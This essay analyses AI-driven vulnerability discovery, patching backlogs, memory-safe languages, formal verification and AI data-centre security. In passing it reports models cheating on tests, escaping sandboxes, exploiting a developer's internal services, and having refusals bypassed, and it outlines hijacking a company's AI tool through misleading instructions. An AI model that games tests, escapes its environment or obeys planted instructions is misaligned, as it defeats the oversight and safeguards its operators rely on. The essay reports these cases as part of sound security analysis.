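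GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so Zhipu can't withdraw it from people who misuse it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in that result. However, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks.

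Nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the lack of a public link is weak evidence that attackers aren't using the model, because they can run it on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they do. Meanwhile, the best restricted models have improved again. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its November model is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from test environments.

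### More flaws and more attacks

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. New entries often describe flaws that had been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as faulty.

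Microsoft's monthly updates have grown even faster. October's update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, and September's fixed nearly 1,000, which was already about ten times the usual number (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft fixed 1,261 flaws in all of 2020, its busiest earlier year. The company attributes the volume to language models. At least 78 of October's flaws were critical, but attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the 1,400 when the update came out.

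VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of catalogued flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. With twice as many flaws, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts count far fewer, with 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, two thirds more than in 2025. Both counts suggest that attacks have grown substantially, though neither measures how much damage they did.

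Most of the growth Google saw came from flaws that companies had already disclosed and patched. Its analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study a patch than to discover a new flaw. In one case, an AI agent working for defenders found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had started by the seventh day. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) counted 37 public exploits for an NGINX flaw a little over a week after its disclosure.

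Fast patching can't prevent every attack either. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average time from patch to exploitation of minus seven days, so attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch exists. This is compatible with Google's finding, because a few flaws exploited months before a patch can pull the average below zero.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. In the first month, it and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

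| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says the need for human review limits how many it can report. It sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without that review. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of all the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic said this rate was low because many reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Recency is now a weaker explanation, because some serious reports are more than 90 days old.

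*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a persistent critic of the project, counts only 217 fixes in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covers the same review, which found another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The sum, 5,083, nearly matches the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so the disagreement is about how many of those reports led to a fix. Anthropic withholds most details from the ledger until a deadline passes, which probably explains why recent patches don't appear there as fixes.

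The number of new fixes between September and November depends heavily on whose count is used. VulnCheck found 15, while Anthropic's count rose by about 208 from the 421 patches on the September dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws over the same period, so even by the higher count of fixes, Claude found possible flaws more than 50 times as fast as maintainers patched them.

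VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,600 or so duplicates as evidence that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Claude had found twice. VulnCheck has better reason to doubt that the 94 per cent confirmation rate from outside firms holds for all the findings. When Anthropic began offering maintainers unreviewed findings, the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. They confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine.

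The security writer Bruce Schneier also distrusts the project's results, partly because Anthropic has released so little detail. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it "weird" that hardly any of the flaws had patches. The number of patches looks low partly because the public figures leave out the project's partners. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without adding anything to Anthropic's ledger.

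Companies do seem to fix their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic says this is mainly because a company can tell its staff to fix its own code, while an open-source project often depends on volunteers, who have to check a stranger's report before they act on it.

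### How many of the flaws are memory errors?

Anthropic's dashboard lists the type of flaw for 95 public catalogue entries. Memory errors account for 65 of them, or 68 per cent, which is close to the 70 per cent that Microsoft and Chromium found in their own code. A safer language would have prevented most of the 65, but probably not all, because two were in Rust code. One was in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and the other was in a Rust file in Suricata, which monitors networks for intruders.

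Verma, who works for the security firm Securin, compared 186 AI-discovered flaws with other flaws from 2026:

| Group of flaws | Memory errors | Injection flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discovered by AI | 50% | 4% |
| All flaws catalogued in 2026 | 18% | 23% |
| Flaws with a public exploit | 10% | 31% |

Elsewhere in the same article, Verma puts the share of memory errors among AI-discovered flaws at 58 per cent. On either figure, memory errors make up a far larger share of the flaws AI finds than of the catalogue as a whole. This is partly because much of the open-source software people search with AI is written in C or C++, where a memory checker can confirm an error automatically. Memory errors may therefore not make up half of all the flaws AI could find.

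The last row weakens the case for safer languages. If attackers mostly use injection flaws, preventing memory errors will stop only a small part of what they do now. Google has found that memory errors are more likely than other flaws to be exploited, but its evidence comes largely from phones and browsers. Public exploits cover a much wider range of software, including many websites, where injection flaws are common. Attackers who want to escape a sandbox or take over a kernel will find memory errors more useful than those totals suggest.

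Verma also warns against assuming that attackers will keep their present habits. Attackers were known to have used 4 of 185 AI-discovered flaws (2.2 per cent), compared with 0.5 per cent of all flaws. Other estimates are lower. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports about 1 per cent, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 2 of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic (0.45 per cent). With so few cases, it is too early to tell whether AI-discovered flaws are unusually dangerous.

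### Can repair clean up old software?

If software has a limited number of flaws, AI could help defenders find and fix nearly all of them, and there would be less need to rewrite it. Experience with the Linux kernel is somewhat encouraging. A developer commenting on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) wrote that the kernel's security team used to receive two or three reports a week, but was receiving five to ten a day by March 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the responsible maintainers usually fixed the problem within days. The developer suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were introducing them, and hoped this meant that a backlog of old bugs was being cleared.

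deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, also expects a good outcome eventually. DeSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, thinks developers will build AI searches into their daily work and that code will become harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition. Developers can run the same models as attackers, and can do so before they release a new version. But another commenter on the LWN article replied that many small projects won't, because they lack the time or dislike the tools.

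A simple model shows when fixing flaws is enough. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that AI could find. Each year, its developers add 100 more, then fix a fraction f of the total. The number of flaws will settle at 100(1 − f)/f, which is 100 if they fix half each year and 900 if they fix a tenth. Suppose also that a safe language prevents two thirds of flaws. The table shows how many flaws would remain after five years if the developers kept the old language, used the safe one only for new code, or used it for new code and translated all the old code at the start.

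| Fraction fixed each year | Old language | Safe language for new code | Old code translated too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One half | 128 | 64 | 43 |
| One tenth | 959 | 713 | 320 |

Developers who fix half of the flaws each year gain little by translating old code, since they would soon have fixed most of them anyway. For those who fix only a tenth each year, translation removes more than half of the flaws that would otherwise remain. The model optimistically assumes that translation adds no new flaws. It also assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and that the number AI can find stays constant.

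Firefox gives reason to doubt that last assumption. After Mozilla had searched the browser with one good model, a better one found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities. Developers who fix everything today's models can find may therefore face a new backlog when the next model arrives. This is a good reason to eliminate memory errors even in software whose developers are keeping up with repairs.

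How often separate searches find the same flaws could show whether defenders are running out of flaws to find. If two teams search a program independently and half of the flaws the second team finds were also found by the first, the first team has probably found about half of what such searches can reveal. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often, but gives no rate. Even a high rate could be misleading, because similar models may find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

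When one model has found a flaw, attackers may soon find it too. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. It will make exceptions for some flaws that nobody can fix so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share. Attackers who find one of these flaws can still exploit it before it is fixed.

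Rewriting can't solve that problem immediately, because owners who are slow to install patches will be slow to install a rewritten program too. Once they install it, that one difficult replacement spares them many urgent patches. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams choose what to patch based on which flaws attackers are exploiting, which machines are exposed and how much damage a break-in would do. The same information could help them choose which old programs to replace.

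So the figures for 2026 support repair for software with a large, paid staff and elimination for software without one, including many of the open-source libraries that the Great Refactor would translate. Companies with enough staff still have good reason to write new code in safe languages, since in the model this halves the number of flaws left after five years.

### A theft that relies on deception

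Some attacks would succeed even if every memory error were gone. For example, thieves could rob a cryptocurrency exchange by deceiving its employees with sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool that the exchange runs for its staff.

A safer language can't prevent a sham interview. It would protect the AI tool only if the thieves needed a memory error to hijack it, not if they used stolen credentials or gave the tool misleading instructions.

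A better operating system might limit what the thieves could do with the tool. If the tool only sorts customers' messages, object capabilities would keep the thieves from reaching the keys that move money. But if the exchange lets the tool approve transfers, the thieves can use it to approve their own, and the kernel will treat those requests as legitimate. The exchange would then have to rely on rules such as a limit on the size of each transfer. Those rules would also help if the thieves used a fake interview to take control of an employee's account.

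## When should secure languages and operating systems take priority over other AI safety work?

Work on secure languages and operating systems deserves priority now if it protects AI developers' own systems or tackles the slow parts of replacing old software elsewhere. Much of the remaining work can either wait a little, because AI is making it cheaper, or be left to companies that will pay for it themselves. A funder judging a particular project has to ask how much risk it would remove for the effort, whether it would be ready before the danger arrives, who else would do it, and what its engineers would otherwise be doing.

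### Comparing unlike projects

A rough way to compare projects is to multiply the risk a finished project would remove by the chance of finishing in time and by the chance that nobody else would have done it. The table does this with invented inputs for three projects that would each take ten people two years.

| Project | Cut in total risk if finished | Chance of finishing in time | Chance nobody else would do it | Expected cut |
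|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proving the software that isolates an AI developer's model servers | 0.10% | 80% | 70% | 0.056% |
| Experiments on why models cheat on tests | 0.30% | 20% | 50% | 0.030% |
| Translating a large company's main product into Rust | 0.10% | 90% | 10% | 0.009% |

The isolation project has the highest expected reduction in risk, even though the experiments would remove three times as much risk if they succeeded. The translation ranks low because the company would probably pay for it anyway. But someone who thinks most of the danger comes from models with the wrong aims might halve the first number for the isolation project, which would lower its expected reduction to 0.028 per cent, slightly below that of the experiments.

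This calculation assumes that the ten people are interchangeable, which they usually aren't. When people in AI safety call engineering the bottleneck, they may mean that researchers have more ideas for experiments than engineers can run, or that AI developers have too few people who can secure networks, kernels and hardware. A shortage of engineers to run experiments is not a reason to hire security specialists. As with MIRI and compiler engineers, keeping a kernel specialist on kernels takes little away from alignment research beyond the money for their salary.

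AI is making it easier to move labour between secure-systems work and other AI safety work. Agents now write both experimental code and proofs, so a developer can switch computing time from one to the other in an afternoon. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running and which properties are worth proving, and skill at one is still hard to transfer to the other.

### What a year of waiting costs

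MIRI's researchers wanted to postpone work on better tools until somebody knew what to build with them. A newer reason to postpone this work is that it will take less effort next year.

Suppose a rewrite would take 8 years at today's pace, but the pace doubles every year, so that after t years the team works 2ᵗ times as fast as today. If the team starts s years from now, it finishes T years from now, where T = log₂(2ˢ + 8 ln 2).

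| Start | Finish, in years from now | Years of work | Delay caused by waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | 2.7 | 2.7 | none |
| In 1 year | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 months |
| In 2 years | 3.3 | 1.3 | 6.5 months |
| In 3 years | 3.8 | 0.8 | 12.6 months |

Waiting a year delays the finish by only two and a half months and saves almost 30 per cent of the team's working time. Whether to wait depends on how much harm the old software does in the meantime. In this model, the team should start now if a year of that harm costs more than about 5.5 times the team's annual wages, or $55 million for a team that costs $10 million a year. The threshold halves with each year of waiting, so if the harm is $20 million a year, that team should start in about a year and a half.

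The model assumes that the doubling continues. If the pace doubles once and then stops improving, waiting a year delays the finish by almost nine months.

Watson and colleagues listed the belief in waiting for cheaper methods as a threat to memory safety. They warned that it could prolong people's exposure by decades, or forever, because somebody can always hope for something cheaper. In February 2025, they thought it entirely unclear whether automatic translation into Rust would ever work. Bun's developers adopted their AI-written version 15 months later, so an owner who had waited would have saved a lot of money. But the warning still applies to owners who never set a date for starting.

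Starting late causes much more delay for steps that AI doesn't speed up. If a regulator needs two years to certify a product and begins a year late, it finishes a year late. The same is true of replacing machines in factories and of getting rival companies to agree on a specification. If the specification has to come before the programming, starting it a year late delays the whole project by less than a year, because the programming will go faster by then. But faster programming shortens the delay only if no other step is slower.

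Suppose the rewritten software also needs new processors that will take five years to design, certify and install. The software can't be useful before then, so on these assumptions the programmers could start 4.7 years from now and still finish in time. Nobody should rely on more than four further doublings, but the example shows why engineers should begin with standards, certification, hardware orders and agreements with the people who will maintain the software. They should also do small trial rewrites early, to find mistakes in the specification while it is still easy to change. Most of the code can come later unless attackers are already exploiting the old version heavily.

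### Securing AI developers' own systems

Protecting model weights scores well on nearly every criterion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres used to train the most advanced models as an unprecedented concentration of value. A few buildings hold the weights, so securing a fairly small amount of software protects a great deal. A thief also has to get through several barriers to reach the weights, which is when better software helps most.

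The usual scale for this protection is the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024. *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains them by the attackers they are meant to stop. Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target.

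Secure software is only part of what the higher levels require. The RAND study identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The list, which Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired and armed break-ins. Software offers even less protection for the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some training techniques in a short conversation.

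Still, the most secure designs depend heavily on the methods that worked for the DARPA helicopter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running finished models. Engineers would divide it into strictly separated parts and prove the rules for communication between them. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, would limit what could leave. RAND thinks developers could build it with today's technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because its software would be fixed and its outside connections limited. A training centre would be harder to run this way because researchers keep changing their code.

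Much of this work has to start years before anyone needs it. Developers can install new software in a finished data centre, but it is hard to move the walls or replace all the chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls this an especially important time to act because companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI developers and chip suppliers, are helping to write a roadmap and a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5). The task force has put construction, hardware and staffing first because work on them must start now for SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029.

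The American government has begun to produce guidance. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 standard and on a separate RAND standard for SL3. That month it also released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out a request for new technical standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Developers are not required to follow the draft's recommendations.

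AI developers would do some of this work without encouragement, because they don't want rivals to steal their products. Nevo doubts this will be enough. A developer whose weights are stolen suffers a commercial loss, but it doesn't bear all the harm a hostile state might do with them. It may also fear that a year of strict security would let a competitor get ahead. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) therefore argues that the government must take responsibility for AI developers' security rather than leave it as a private business decision.

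There may not be much time to do this work. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If the signatories are right, models will soon do most of the work inside these data centres. The Hugging Face incident began when models exploited flaws in OpenAI's internal services, so the sandboxes and internal tools that models use need the same priority as the servers that store the weights.

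### Which other software comes next

After AI developers' systems, the best targets for this work are small programs that many others depend on, such as hypervisors. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart, so a flaw in it can expose every cloud customer sharing that computer. AI agents often run in virtual machines too.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests several such programs and gives a formula for the effort of proving them correct. The formula is based on limited evidence that this effort grows with the square of a program's length. Its reference point is seL4, which has 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years to prove correct. If AI speeds up the work by a factor of *a*, a program of *n* lines needs 20(*n*/10,000)²/*a* person-years. The table assumes a tenfold speed-up.

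| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Person-years to prove |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Firecracker | runs virtual machines for Amazon | 50,000 | 50 |
| zlib | compresses data | 55,000 | 61 |
| libcurl | transfers files over the internet | 149,000 | 444 |
| KVM | is the hypervisor built into Linux | 150,000 | 450 |
| SQLite | stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 487 |

The essay puts Linux at about 40 million lines, twice Heiser's figure. By the essay's formula, verifying all of that code would take 32 million person-years. If effort grows only in proportion to length, it would take about 4,000 person-years at the rate of the xv6 proof. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for very large programs. The essay predicted that AI would make proofs 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 was already 9 to 16 times faster than the formula predicts.

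If the formula is even roughly right, engineers should divide a program before they try to prove it correct. Proving KVM in one piece would take 450 person-years, but proving it as ten separate parts of 15,000 lines would take 45 in total. The real saving would be smaller because engineers would also have to prove that the parts work together. They can also prove only the most sensitive part. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up encrypted connections for a program called WireGuard.

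For many libraries, translation into Rust should come before proof. At IFP's budget of a dollar a line, translating zlib would cost about $55,000. At $300,000 per person-year, 61 person-years of proof would cost about $18 million, over 300 times as much. The proof could also rule out errors that Rust's compiler can't detect, but for most libraries the money would do more good spent on hundreds of translations.

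A new version also needs users. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but most developers still use OpenSSL, which isn't verified. Programs written for OpenSSL would need changes to use miTLS. A funder should ask who has agreed to use a program before paying to verify it.

The small computers inside cameras, cars and factory machines often run short programs that are easy to rewrite, but many owners never update them. A camera sold in 2027 that lasts 15 years may keep its flaws until 2042, and each further year of sales adds more such cameras. For these devices, changing what manufacturers may sell is therefore more urgent than rewriting the software in those already sold. Watson and colleagues think nearly all new security-critical systems could have strong memory safety by 2037, and nearly all new ordinary ones by 2047.

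### Why the market doesn't solve it

Suppose the shop is choosing between two order systems, one of which costs 10 per cent more because its maker rewrote it in Rust. The owner can compare prices and features but can't count the flaws in either system, and both salespeople promise excellent security, so the owner buys the cheaper one. If thieves later exploit a memory error in it, the shop and its customers bear most of the loss, while the maker keeps the money from the sale.

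Watson and colleagues think the lack of memory safety may be a market failure, because makers save money immediately by leaving it out, while the harm comes later and falls on many other people. Buyers then spend heavily on security products to protect the faulty software, much as drivers once bought kits to make badly designed cars safer.

Even buyers willing to pay more for safer products have trouble specifying what they need. In early 2025 there was no widely accepted way to request or check for a stack canary, let alone anything stronger. Watson and colleagues want a standard that defines levels of memory safety without naming a technology. A hospital could then require strong memory safety in its contracts, and suppliers could provide it with Rust or CHERI. Insurers could use the same definition to set prices, and courts could use it to decide whether a maker was careless. But makers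 are waiting for customers to demand safer products, and governments can't reasonably require products that hardly anyone sells. A published timetable would help with both problems, but if the deadlines came too early, failed projects could discredit the whole idea.

The market works better for large companies that run their own software, because they bear the losses when it is broken into. Google added bounds checks to C++ code throughout its services, which slowed them by less than 1 per cent. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, replaced a system based on NGINX with one written in Rust and found the new one more efficient as well as safer. Donors have little reason to pay for work like this. The market works worst for open-source libraries, where every user benefits from a repair and each can hope that someone else will pay for it.

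Governments have mostly relied on persuasion. In December 2023, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged software makers to publish roadmaps for moving to memory-safe languages. The White House made a similar appeal two months later. CISA and the FBI then asked makers to publish their roadmaps by the start of 2026, but compliance was voluntary. Android, the best-documented success, owes little to these appeals, because its developers had begun to change languages about four years before the first one.

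The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, which requires makers of most digital products to design them securely and fix their vulnerabilities. Its main duties are set to apply from December 2027. A revised directive on product liability lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software sold after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover a business's losses, so the shop could not use it to recover money lost to thieves. Neither law explicitly requires memory safety, and it is too early to tell whether they will change how makers write software.

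Procurement could work faster, since a government can refuse to buy a product without making it illegal. IFP wants American agencies to favour memory-safe software when they buy. It also proposes the Great Refactor, a translation of open-source libraries, for which the government would provide $50 million to $75 million and technology companies would pay 30 to 40 per cent of the cost.

### Who is paying for secure software

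Investors have become much more interested in proof tools. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that &Truth, founded early in 2026, raised the $70 million from unnamed AI safety and venture-capital investors. &Truth says that AI can make verification at least 100 times faster and that its own tools add another factor of 100, but it published no test results for either figure. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the start of Kmett's work at MIRI, is still funding the field. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*, reports that his fund is backing Sequent, a London company that raised $2.2 million for a tool to search for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

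&Truth raised nearly as much in one funding round as the £59 million ARIA has for its whole programme. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit connected to OpenAI, could spend far more. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, it will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI. $100 million of that would pay for the Great Refactor.

AI developers are doing some of the work themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences against cyberattack are no longer sufficient. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Kim notes that the proofs cover 239 points where other programs can call the libraries, or about two per library.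 The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and programs that do one thing at a time.

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if they rely on finding bugs faster than attackers do. It calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", which is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. Galois sells verification, and Anthropic sells models that now write proofs. Computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) makes a related argument in *Prediction*. As AI-written code spreads, Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

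These are good arguments for proof over patching or reviewing, but they don't show how proof compares with research on models' aims. They also don't resolve the concern in the more sceptical essay that cautious organisations won't adopt verified code. So much private money is going into proof tools that another donation to them will probably achieve less than it would have two years ago. Donors could do more by paying people to write specifications, help volunteer maintainers adopt new versions, and secure the libraries that no company can profit from.

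### Could better tools make AI more dangerous?

Better tools could also speed up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe. Android's developers spent less time reviewing Rust code than C++ code, and AI developers might also save time. Proof checkers could have a larger effect. They check each attempted proof without human help, so developers can use them to reward models during training. A model that gets better at proving programs correct may also get better at other kinds of reasoning.

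The size of this effect varies by project. If a project sped up AI progress by 1 per cent, an advance five years away would arrive about 18 days sooner. Delaying the theft of a dangerous model by several months could easily be worth that speed-up. The leading developers also have such large budgets that a small donor's money would rarely speed them up by as much as 1 per cent. Some security work even slows research down, as the fixed software and limited connections of RAND's data centre would.

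A funder who takes the objection seriously can still fund isolation, standards, and the use of existing AI tools to secure small, widely used programs. Training much stronger AI provers is riskier, and companies such as &Truth already have plenty of money for proof tools.
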